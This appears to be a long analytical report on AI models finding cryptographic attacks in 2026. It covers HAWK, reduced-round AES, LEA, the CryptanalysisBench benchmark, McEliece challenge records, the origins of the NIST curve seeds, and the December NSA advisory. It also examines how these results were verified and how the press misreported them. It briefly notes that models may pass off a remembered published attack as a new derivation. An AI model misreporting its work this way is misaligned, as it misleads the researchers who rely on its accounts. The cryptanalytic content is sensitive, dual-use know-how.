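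| The Möbius Bridge removes the ninth key guess | Work through the algebra or run a short program |
| The AES attack takes 2^89.3 encryptions | Recount the operations in every step |

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme because of the second and third claims, which no one can test by running the attack at full size. The recovered HAWK-256 keys show that the method works, but not how much computation recovering a larger key would take. The HAWK proof was still easier to check than the AES estimate, because it uses standard algebra and each step is either right or wrong. The AES total comes from a long series of optimizations, and a small mistake in any of them would change the total without making the attack fail.

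### Saarinen's and Apon's proposals

Within hours of the HAWK announcement, participants on the pqc-forum had moved on to discussing how the field should handle such claims in future. Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target, so that outsiders can check them easily.

Saarinen followed this rule when he used AI to attack challenge versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. He published the recovered secret keys and checked them with the contest's official scripts.

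Anthropic's two papers largely meet this standard because they include the HAWK-256 program, the attack on a miniature AES and the Lean proof. Checking the AES attack still took nearly a month, and testing it on a miniature cipher can't confirm how much work the attack needs at full size.

The June attack on HAWK sometimes succeeded for n = 8, so a demonstration at that size alone would have looked like good evidence that the attack worked. The problem became visible only when Saarinen compared n = 8 with n = 16. Authors who make claims about how an attack scales should probably have to show results at several sizes and explain why the trend continues.

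Apon proposed a community standard for judging AI-generated claims. He warned that without one, the field would receive more claims than people could ever agree on, and nobody would have the resources to run their own verifier on every claim. He modeled the proposal on a list by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong.

Aaronson wrote his list in 2008 for papers by people, and it would need some changes for papers by language models. Two of its signs are that the authors didn't use TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, and that the paper doesn't build on earlier work. Language models write fluent TeX and cite plenty of literature, so these signs no longer separate serious papers from hopeless ones. Other signs are still useful, such as a conflict with a known impossibility result that the authors never mention.

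A single claim can create a lot of work, even when a person made it. In early August 2026, for example, Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm that was supposed to solve the dihedral coset problem in polynomial time. If it worked, a large quantum computer could threaten much of lattice cryptography, not just one candidate such as HAWK.

Saarinen tried to formalize the paper so that a computer could check it. He formalized the algorithm but not the proof, where at least two lemmas looked wrong. On August 9 Apon published a paper identifying a theorem that the proof needed but lacked. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then showed that the algorithm can't be both correct and faster than exponential, and released Lean code so that anyone could check their argument. Simon had thanked Ragavan in his own paper for help with one of its consequences.

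Cryptographers settled this claim quickly, in about two weeks. But that took at least five specialists, who looked into it because the claim was so alarming. A modest claim about an obscure cipher would attract far fewer volunteers.

### What machine-checked proofs can and can't do

Three years earlier, requiring machine-checked proofs would have been unrealistic. *Machine-checking post-quantum cryptography* (2023), a set of lecture slides, explains why NIST didn't ask for them when it invited new signature schemes. The full process for Kyber, an encryption scheme that NIST had already selected, had taken many people more than three years. The tools were made for experts and automated little of the work, and people writing new proofs often needed help from the tools' developers.

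Language models have changed this considerably. Saarinen published a computer-checked proof about the June attack on HAWK ten days after the attack appeared. He predicts that conferences that already ask authors for working code will also ask for machine-checkable proofs, at least when a proof is a paper's main contribution. He notes that the full versions of some conference papers now run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read. Checking those proofs by computer would be a clear improvement, since it is quite possible that nobody checks them now.

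Green's reservation about Lean is that someone still has to check that the formal theorem is the intended one. One of Saarinen's slides illustrates this with a theorem from OpenAI on how hard it is to find even roughly the closest point of a lattice. The theorem and its proof take only six lines of Lean, but they use terms such as "NPHardPromise" that are defined elsewhere. To know what OpenAI proved, a reader has to look up those definitions and check that they match their names.

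This is harder in cryptography than in most of mathematics. Security proofs usually describe a game between an attacker and an honest user, with rules about what the attacker may see and do. If a rule is slightly wrong, even a flawless proof may not apply to real attackers. Saarinen adds that Lean's support for such proofs is still developing.

The Lean theorem in the AES paper doesn't cover the attack's running time, which is the paper's main result. To formalize the running time, someone would have to define exactly what counts as one step and describe the whole attack in those terms. Until there is an easy way to do this, experts will have to check running-time estimates themselves.

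A checked proof may also fail to help people understand why a result is true. Saarinen recalls that in 2021 someone asked the mathematician Peter Scholze who, besides the authors, understood a proof that a team was formalizing. Scholze guessed that the computer did, along with Johan Commelin, a member of the team. Saarinen expects that some future security proofs will be too complex for any human to follow and that cryptographers will need them anyway.

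### Who will review the papers

Reviewers were short of time well before Anthropic's announcement. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the field's main conferences and its preprint archive. According to the minutes of its October 2025 board meeting, the archive's editors had rejected half of the latest round of submissions as AI-produced, the work was taking too much of their time, and the association needed a formal policy on AI (IACR, 2025).

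At that time, AI authorship was a convenient sign of a worthless paper. Editors can't rely on it any more, as the HAWK and AES results show, because a model did most of the mathematics in both and the results are correct. Editors now have to judge the content, which takes much longer than recognizing the style. IACR members have been debating the question in an online discussion, "IACR in the Age of AI".

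The cryptographer who replied to Green says many useful papers combine two known protocols, prove that the combination is secure and provide an implementation. The idea may be obvious, but the details take expertise, and engineers without it have often made mistakes. If a model can produce such a paper in a few hours, the cryptographer expects conferences to receive far more of them than they can review and each to count for less, even when a person wrote it without help. The cryptographer would like machine-checkable proofs to become the default but expects universities to adapt slowly.

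Anthropic also predicts that people will become the bottleneck, as in software security, where models already report bugs faster than maintainers can fix them. It announced an academic workshop on the subject. Models could do some of the reviewing, and Saarinen finds it extremely useful to have models from different companies check each other's work, because their training differs. Cong Ling, whose group conceded the error in its June attack, was less comfortable with the trend and wrote on the pqc-forum that using AI to check proofs was becoming "an increasingly serious issue".

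Reviewers may not have access to the same models as the authors. Green said he has neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend on it. Saarinen called for powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and compared restrictions on closed American models with the US government's attempts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s.

### Who gets the credit

Green listed credit among the questions he couldn't answer, and it is awkward to assign for the HAWK attack. Anthropic's forum post attributed the discovery to Claude, "with minimal technical guidance from people", but the paper's two authors, Straznickas and Weis, are human. They needed the HAWK team's help to credit earlier work correctly. A model trained on the literature can easily use an idea without making clear where it came from, and an operator from another field may not recognize the idea.

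Naming human authors makes someone answerable for mistakes. Nasr and Carlini didn't have the main idea of the AES attack, but they spent time checking it, which seems a good reason to put their names on the paper. Luo's rival attack on HAWK was first released as an anonymous preprint, so nobody was answerable for it until Luo's forum post.

Saarinen objects that OpenAI and Anthropic make research sound like a matter of single prompts, whereas he tested the June attack by making a plan, working in small steps and checking each one. The published AES messages show that a researcher can sometimes get a result while giving the model very little guidance. But this is only one case, and Saarinen's account is probably closer to how most cryptographers used these models in the summer of 2026.

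## How the results were reported and misread

Nearly every news article about the two attacks said that neither affected a system in use. Most misunderstandings came from headlines, social media posts and companies' marketing pages, where omitting a few words could change the meaning.

### HAWK doesn't encrypt anything

On July 29, 辰逸 (2026), a user of the investment platform Longport, wrote that Claude Mythos had found "a way to break post-quantum encryption". But HAWK is a signature scheme, so breaking it would let someone forge signatures, not read messages. The attack doesn't affect ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for agreeing on encryption keys.

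The difference affects how urgently companies have to act. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, so long-lived secrets need protection early. *Anthropic's AI Broke Post-Quantum Cryptography in 60 Hours*, an undated blog post from Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI agents, used this danger to argue that the HAWK result made post-quantum preparation urgent. But HAWK is a signature scheme, and recorded traffic doesn't help an attacker forge signatures. The closest equivalent risk for signatures is a device that trusts the same key for decades, because anyone who breaks the scheme in that time can sign malicious updates for it.

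Four months later, Anthropic did publish a result about post-quantum encryption. It is unrelated to HAWK's symmetry or the Möbius Bridge, but people searching for the July attacks can easily confuse it with them. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that attacks the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At the sizes in use, the algorithm is far slower than attacks researchers already knew. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) included the qualifier "theoretical".

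### AES lost three rounds before the attack

The Longport post also claimed that the model had "cracked two different encryption systems", the second of which protects emails and bank transactions. Mythos Preview had attacked AES-128 with three of its ten rounds removed, and even that attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts.

Antipov (2026), *Claude Mythos Preview отказался работать по скрипту*, is a July 30 article on a Russian security site. Its headline made the same claim, and translates as "refused to follow the script and accidentally hacked a modern encryption system". The article explains that the model attacked a simplified AES and that banks are in no immediate danger. "Accidentally" is wrong too, since a researcher had spent days pressing the model to find this kind of attack.

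The OECD runs a database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Its entry *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) correctly mentions "weakened versions" but describes both AES and HAWK as "widely used encryption standards". HAWK had not become a standard, and nobody used it. The same entry covers cyberattacks on Hugging Face and Modal Labs, so a reader could easily mistake the research for another cyberattack.

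### HAWK-256 was a practice target

*HAWK-256 Cryptanalysis* (2026), which the security company Security Arsenal published on the day of the announcement, rates the feasibility of exploiting the attack as "High" because it takes under four hours on an ordinary server. That running time is for HAWK-256, which the designers released only for cryptanalysts to attack. For HAWK-512, the main step would take the same server millions of years.

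Ars Technica reported that the flaw in HAWK "rendered it broken", without specifying in that sentence which version was broken or in what sense. HAWK-512 no longer had the security its designers claimed, which was enough to end HAWK's candidacy, but nobody could recover a HAWK-512 key in practice.

Dan Goodin, who covers security for Ars Technica, by contrast understated the results in a list of caveats. He described them as "moderately reducing the work" and the systems tested as weakened versions supplied by their designers. He was right about the HAWK keys that Anthropic recovered, which came from a challenge version. But the theorem behind the attack also covers HAWK-512, where it reduces the work by a factor of at least four trillion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, which they would be unlikely to do if the attack had solved only their challenge version. Cryptanalysts chose seven-round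 AES as a target themselves, rather than getting it from the designers of AES.

TweakTown's undated article *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* also mixed up the two results. It says the model attacked a version of HAWK "with only seven rounds", but HAWK has no rounds; the reduced-round attack was on AES-128. A chatbot below the article, which answers questions from the site's own coverage, repeats the mistake.

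### Neither attack exploits a software bug

Mythos Preview's findings in April included programming errors in cryptographic libraries, which probably encouraged people to treat the July results the same way. On July 28, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* criticized some coverage for describing the new findings as only implementation flaws. The new findings concern a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and the formula of the AES S-box, which are parts of the algorithms' designs that a software update can't change.

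Security Arsenal understood that the flaw was mathematical but responded as if it were a software bug. It noted that HAWK-256 had no CVE number, the industry's label for a known software vulnerability. Its main advice, to move to a standardized algorithm, would have been sensible for HAWK users, but nobody had deployed the scheme. It also supplied rules for finding HAWK on company computers. One of them searches for files with "hawk" in the name, which would mostly find unrelated files or researchers' test code.

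Anthropic's researchers generated the HAWK-256 keys themselves and recovered them on their own server, but the cloud-security company Aviatrix described the research as a break-in. It wrote that an attacker had used the HAWK flaw to gain higher privileges, move from system to system and steal sensitive data, none of which happened. Aviatrix's page follows the usual outline of an incident report, so the company may have filled in a template.

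### NIST didn't confirm the attack

*Claude Mythos Discovers Flaw in HAWK Post-Quantum Signature Algorithm*, an entry in the automated news digest Daily News, falsely states that the flaw "was confirmed by NIST within an hour of disclosure". The entry is undated, but it mentions HAWK's withdrawal, so it appeared on July 29 or later.

Daniel Apon posted the first public confirmation about five hours after the announcement. He doesn't work for NIST, but he posted it on a mailing list that NIST runs, which may explain why people mistook it for a confirmation from NIST.

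Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), a reassuring article from August 3, makes a smaller mistake about the contest by placing HAWK in NIST's "fourth round". HAWK was in the third round of the contest for additional signatures. The fourth round was part of the earlier contest, in which SIKE failed.

### Figures without their conditions

Some of the most repeated phrases came from Anthropic's own announcement. Its introduction describes the HAWK attack as "effectively cutting its key strength in half" and the AES attack as an improvement of "200-800×". The next paragraph says that no production software has to change. Readers learn only further down that the larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack and that the AES attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts.

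The subheading of *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reads "Mythos halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours". A Longport post the next day explained this as meaning that HAWK was "twice as easy to crack". That greatly understates the attack, because losing a single bit of strength already makes an attack twice as easy. The announcement's figures for HAWK-256 imply that the attack became 2^26, or about 67 million, times easier, while the paper's figures imply a factor of about 17 million.

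"Half" is also approximate. A drop from 64 bits to 38 is about 41%. "Half" is closer to the heuristic estimates for the larger versions, in which HAWK-512 loses about 46% of its bits and HAWK-1024 about 49%.

The reported AES speedup grew as people repeated it. Enterprise DNA wrote that Mythos had "improved AES attacks 800x in 60 hours", which omits the lower end of the range and the fact that the attack was on reduced-round AES. It also used the time for the HAWK search; the AES attack took about a week. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, The New York Times reported a speedup of 200 to 1,000 times and attributed the figure to Anthropic. Antipov repeated this range, and a Slashdot commenter quoted it as "more than 1000 times faster". The highest estimate in Nasr and Carlini's paper is about 830 times. The Times may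 have rounded this up or received a different figure before publication.

All these versions also omit that the speedup applies only to the attacker's calculations, not to collecting the data.

### Headlines and the articles below them

Several careful articles had alarming headlines, and many readers see only the headline. Two examples are Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* and SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), which the table compares with three others.

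| Outlet | Headline | What the article explains |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, from The New York Times, July 28 | "Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms" | The attack concerns a "watered-down" AES, and the immediate effects are minimal |
| SC Media, July 29 | "discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES" | The attacks target the HAWK-256 challenge and seven of ten AES rounds |
| Antipov, July 30 | "accidentally hacked a modern encryption system" (translated) | The AES in use is unaffected |
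| Live Science, August 7 | "is your data under threat?" | The next line begins with "No" |
| The Decoder | "vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms that secure the internet" | The AES was a reduced version, and systems in use face no immediate impact |

The Hacker News ran an accurate headline, which began "Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme" and also mentioned the seven-round AES attack. But the article's web address could mislead anyone who saw only the link, because it ends at "cracked post quantum" and omits "test scheme".

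Headlines could be accurate without being much longer. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026) is accurate with just the extra word "Reduced-Round". CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* is vaguer, but the line below it specifies "a simplified version of AES".

Even some careful articles were out of date when they appeared. On July 31, two days after HAWK's withdrawal, eSecurity Planet still reported that NIST was evaluating the scheme, and Live Science reported the same on August 7. Both relied on Anthropic's announcement, which was correct when it was published. The Hacker News added a dated update to its article on the day of the withdrawal.

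The articles also speculated more about the future than about the present. In the Slashdot extracts, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, asks whether people can be comfortable that strong encryption will still be safe in two years. His question about future models is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the July attack brought anyone close to breaking full AES.

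### Dismissing both results

Other readers concluded that the results meant almost nothing. In an undated discussion on a news page run by the security company zkSecurity, an unsigned comment called the targets "a weakened AES toy and a fresh paper scheme". Neither was in use, but HAWK dated from 2022 and had reached the last nine candidates in NIST's contest, and seven-round AES had been a standard research target for more than two decades.

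Specialists had settled on the weakened version of AES-128 long before Claude attacked it. One Slashdot reader argued that it is easy to weaken a cipher in some odd way and then claim a "novel" attack on it, which would be a fair criticism if Anthropic had designed the weakened version.

Another reader guessed on July 29 that the AES improvement was "just code optimization". This is partly right, because the attack gains nothing from the Möbius Bridge without further optimizations, but a faster program alone couldn't have removed a key guess. A third reader, who had seen the paper's abstract, summed up the result better than many headlines had, saying it made seven-round AES "8 bits more broken than it already was" without reducing the safety margin.

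The best-informed dismissal came from the cryptographer Jon Callas, in a July 31 mailing-list message titled *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* (Callas, 2026). He accepted the AES attack as a real result but considered it "not a big deal" because it targets a version of the cipher with fewer rounds and needs an impossible amount of data. He thought it wouldn't have been publishable if a human had done it. He compared the model to a dog that plays checkers and always loses, and expected the model to get better.

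Callas is right about the practical significance, but his view on publication seems too harsh because human researchers have published smaller improvements to seven-round attacks.

He also recalled an older attack on all rounds of AES-256 with a complexity of about 2^100, and suspected that the new one wasn't as good. He was writing from memory, and was probably thinking of a 2009 attack that assumes the attacker can get data encrypted under several keys with a known relationship. The new attack needs data from only one key, so their complexities aren't directly comparable.

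### A correction from PostQuantum.com

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, published on PostQuantum.com, criticizes other coverage and corrects an earlier article by the same author. That article, *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* (June 2025), claimed that AI attacks "implementations and the people using them, never the math". The author now says the broader claim, that cryptographic mathematics would stay out of AI's reach, was wrong. The 2025 article also said that the best attacks on seven-round AES didn't come from AI, which was true at the time.

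The 2025 article went wrong by focusing on one use of AI, training a neural network on encrypted data so that it would learn to decrypt. This doesn't work on a good cipher, because a key with one wrong bit gives results as useless as a completely random key, so training gives no signal that the network is getting closer. Mythos Preview instead worked more like a human cryptanalyst. The author had given this possibility only two sentences and a hedge, and later promised to add a section on it to the article, along with a dated correction.

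The author still defends the old title's claim because no deployed encryption has been broken. In the old article, the author discussed the S-box's algebraic structure and argued that even an attack reducing AES to 2^100 operations would be infeasible. The author now writes that the Möbius Bridge "is that attack". This slightly overstates how well the article anticipated it, because the new attack's 2^89.3 applies to seven rounds, while the best attack on all ten still takes about 2^126.

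## AI attacks on other ciphers, July to December 2026

On July 28, Anthropic reported the attacks on HAWK and AES and, briefly, progress against five other algorithms. Over the summer, researchers inside and outside the company used language models to find flaws in about twenty more schemes, almost none of them in use. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had also found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

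### LEA, Serpent and three smaller results

LEA is a 24-round block cipher for small, low-power devices and part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 units of work, so nobody could run it. Mythos Preview found an attack that recovers the key of 13-round LEA from fewer than 2^30 plaintexts (about 17 gigabytes of data) in under an hour on a desktop computer.

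This is a much larger improvement than the one on AES, and Anthropic's researchers could check it by recovering keys they had chosen at random. The announcement gives the running time as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another, perhaps because some keys are harder to recover. As of July, Anthropic hadn't worked out how the attack extends to 14 rounds, so it is unclear whether LEA's safety margin has shrunk. The full cipher has 11 more rounds than the version attacked, and devices that use it are unaffected.

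Serpent, the runner-up in the contest that produced AES, has 32 rounds. Published attacks on six rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic calls its own six-round attack practical but gives no figures for it. The attack does not threaten full Serpent, which has 26 more rounds.

The other three gains, on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, were all smaller than tenfold, or about three bits. Hash functions condense data of any length into a short digest. A gain of three bits matters only when an attack is already close to practical. An attack on SHA-1 was already practical, since researchers had produced two files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017.

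Anthropic promised to publish the full LEA results after more work and hoped to release details of the others soon. No LEA paper seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders can't check the attack.

### A benchmark of 191 schemes

Anthropic also helped build *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 tasks in which a model tries to break one cryptographic scheme per task. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic and the others at universities. One author, Orr Dunkelman, co-wrote the 2010 paper that introduced multisets to attacks on AES.

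Most of the schemes are losing entries from four NIST contests. The first tier contains 49 schemes that people have already broken in practice. The second contains 142 schemes for which, with a few exceptions, the authors found no practical attack in the literature. Many of these may have no practical attack, so most also come in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains shortened versions of well-known ciphers, including seven-round AES.

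A model gets the scheme's source code and two hours to write a program that attacks it. The program must succeed against fresh secrets, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. In tasks where random guessing would succeed half the time, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds.

The table shows how many schemes each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

| Model | Known practical break (of 49) | No known practical break (of 142), any version | The same, at full strength |
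|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

The academics could use Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, only because they were working with Anthropic. They couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

The five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength, but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself. Ten of the breaks exploited programming mistakes in the designers' sample code. The other two schemes had gaps in their specifications that allowed an insecure program.

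The results for weakened versions need a similar correction. Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose how to weaken many of the schemes, and some of these choices introduced flaws unrelated to the schemes' design. Eight or nine of each model's successes depended on such flaws.

On the first tier, a model may remember a published attack, even though the agents weren't allowed to search for one. While attacking a cipher called TRIAD, Mythos 5 noted that "it was broken, known attacks exist" and that it had to work from first principles. Fluri and colleagues admit that such an instruction may lead models to present a remembered attack as a new derivation.

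They tried to control for this with AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean contest. Researchers published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. The test used a misuse of the scheme in which someone uses the same secret with many different public values. Four of six models recovered the secret when they had at least 25 such values. None recovered it with 15 values, where the published method takes about an hour, or with 11, where it takes about 33 hours. The successful models used simpler mathematics, and none rediscovered the published method.

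Two hours is much less than the week Mythos Preview spent on AES. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 first-tier schemes, up from 42. One of the additional five was SIKE, which it broke in 8.9 hours using Castryck and Decru's published attack. In most of the second-tier tasks that it solved only with the extra time, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run but hadn't finished a working program.

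Newer models also did much better than those from a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke nine of the 49 first-tier schemes, and Sonnet 5 broke 37.

The benchmark counts only attacks that someone can run, so a model could make considerable theoretical progress without improving its score. The Möbius Bridge, for example, would earn no points, even though seven-round AES is in the challenge set.

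### The flaws in SpoC and KINDI

SpoC is an authenticated cipher, which encrypts data and detects tampering. It was a candidate in NIST's contest for ciphers for small devices. Its 128-bit version handles empty messages unsafely, and an attacker who can choose two inputs can use this to recover the entire key. Earlier published attacks either worked only on shortened versions or needed large amounts of data to attack a smaller version.

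Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported it before. The mathematics is simple, so human reviewers probably missed the attack because few had looked closely at this case. NIST chose another cipher, and the flaw is unlikely to affect anyone.

KINDI is a method for agreeing on encryption keys, and its designers entered it in NIST's first post-quantum contest. Many such schemes encrypt the recovered message again to check that nobody has altered the ciphertext. KINDI's designers left out this step to save time, and gave a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof relied on a lemma that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same shared key, and used this to recover the secret key from the scheme's responses to such changes.

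NIST didn't select KINDI either. The error is still a useful warning about security proofs, because the designers relied on a false lemma when they removed a standard protection. A machine-checked proof would have exposed the error.

### McEliece challenges and other research designs

Some of the strongest results came from people outside the AI companies. In his August workshop talk, Saarinen reported five new records in a contest on McEliece encryption. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran the contest in 2023 and 2024, with cash prizes for recovering the keys of small versions. The hardest challenge anyone solved before the deadline was TII-83.

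| Challenge | Time | Memory | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII-252 | 6 min 15 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 3 min 11 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-240 | 3 min 6 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-213 | 6 h 45 min | 144 GiB | 28-processor server |
| TII-129 | 4 h 30 min | 80 GiB | 28-processor server |

Saarinen calculates that these keys would have earned $50,000 two years earlier. His method, HOVER, came out of experiments with AI models and extends an attack published earlier in 2026 by the cryptographer Tobias Hemmert. HOVER uses linear algebra to find a number system hidden in the public key, which the earlier attack had to search for.

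The challenge labels make the records seem harder to set than they were. Each label is the work a crude brute-force search would take, in bits. The challenge labelled 252 took minutes on a laptop, while the one labelled 129 took hours on a server. HOVER works well only for particular parameters, and the contest deliberately varied the parameters to encourage research. Classic McEliece, the version the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2026, uses different parameters. Saarinen notes that most of the year's attacks of this kind would take more than 2^256 steps against it, so his records don't threaten it.

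In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents that proposed and tested possible flaws in published designs by themselves. A researcher then decided whether the evidence amounted to a break. Eight designs failed at their stated parameters or lacked a property their designers claimed.

One attack broke a commitment scheme, which is supposed to bind a sender to one message before the sender reveals it. The attack let the sender open the commitment to any message. Another attack let voters in an electronic voting protocol prove how they had voted, which makes it easier to buy votes. A third produced two readable messages of the same length with the same digest.

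These were research designs, and none seems to be in wide use. In each case the designers made a mistake in how they built on the underlying hard problem, which itself remained hard. The agents also attacked three other designs without breaking them, although those designs' guarantees were narrower than a casual reader might think.

The agents looked for errors across many little-studied designs, while in the work on HAWK and AES, Mythos Preview improved attacks that specialists had been refining for years. Finding many such errors is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than improving those attacks, but it could remove more bad designs.

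### Where the standard elliptic curves came from

In October, Claude solved an old puzzle about cryptography in everyday use, though the solution didn't break any of it. The signature scheme ECDSA uses points on an elliptic curve. Each of NIST's standard curves, including the popular P-256, depends on a published number called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people worried that it had chosen them to plant a weakness.

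In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find out how the NSA had made the seeds. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, explains that they came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums this up as "just timestamps". The finding contradicts a popular story that an NSA employee had derived the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

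Anthropic donated the bounty to the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, and donating it tripled the amount to $36,864. The discovery makes deliberate tampering with the curves much less likely, and Anthropic told users they didn't need to do anything. But the discovery is not evidence that the curves would resist a new attack, a question that became urgent less than seven weeks later.

### A quantum attack that nobody could run

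In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. 科技日报's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes how they grew. On November 27, Scott Aaronson wrote that an AI laboratory would soon announce a major theoretical result that didn't threaten existing systems. He had also heard rumours of other results that would threaten them. Another rumour was that a laboratory had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. On November 29, 21 leading cryptographers announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose such discoveries.

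On November 30 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, including the one describing its quantum attack on the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The review group, which saw the papers before publication, estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even at the standards' lowest security levels (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Trying every key of a 256-bit cipher would take only 2^256. The group called the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster in theory but far too slow at any realistic size.

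The group also found no new attack for ordinary computers and no improvement against lattices with less structure. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, so even a theoretical weakness deserves attention. The attack doesn't endanger that traffic. The group expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical.

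Anthropic published Lean versions of its proofs, and the computer check confirms that each formal theorem is correct. At the time of release, only AI models had compared those formal statements with the papers, the step that Green had warned needs a human expert.

### Weaknesses in cryptography that people use

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA urged operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had contacted the government beforehand. The NSA and two other US agencies confirmed in a joint statement that the companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

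British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to reports collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, was more alarmed. He wrote that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

OpenAI and Anthropic resolved part of the uncertainty on December 5, when they said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that "protects the internet" (Alspach, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). They didn't name the algorithms, but they said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, so the discoveries must be separate from the November lattice attack. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that the week's conflicting warnings had unsettled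 financial markets.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda inferred from the NSA's wording that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, such as P-256 and Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The advisory told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but didn't tell them to look for RSA. It also accepted P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys as temporary choices. Valsorda thought the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm wouldn't be urgent without progress in building quantum computers.

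Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list more cautiously. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list would probably have included them even without a new attack. This considerably weakens Valsorda's main argument.

Valsorda's second clue was that the NSA now accepted a widely available method that combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve key exchange, although it had previously advised against such combinations. This suggests that the agency was in a hurry, but a serious weakness in any common algorithm could explain the hurry. His reading is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish which algorithms are weak.

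The December discoveries are therefore the first in this period that the companies and governments say affect cryptography in use. They are also the hardest to assess, because nobody has published an attack, its running time or the key sizes it can break. HAWK's designers could study a proof and run a program before they withdrew their scheme, but most users of elliptic curves and RSA had to decide how to respond from a few official statements.

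## What the case implies for vetting standards and replacing algorithms

On August 3, five days after HAWK's designers withdrew it, Entrust called the attack good news because NIST's evaluation process had worked as intended. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* had made the same argument on the day of the announcement. Teams submit candidates so that others can attack them in public, and this attack came before anyone had built a product on HAWK. The attack was also on a problem that NIST's May report had said needed more study, module-LIP in the kind of number field HAWK uses.

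HAWK had already passed two rounds of review, and NIST promoted it to a third, writing that the known techniques didn't seem to apply. Van Gent and Pulles came close to an attack, but nobody published the missing step for ten months after they presented their theorem at NIST's own conference. The contest relies largely on volunteers, who choose what to attack, so a promising lead can easily go unfollowed.

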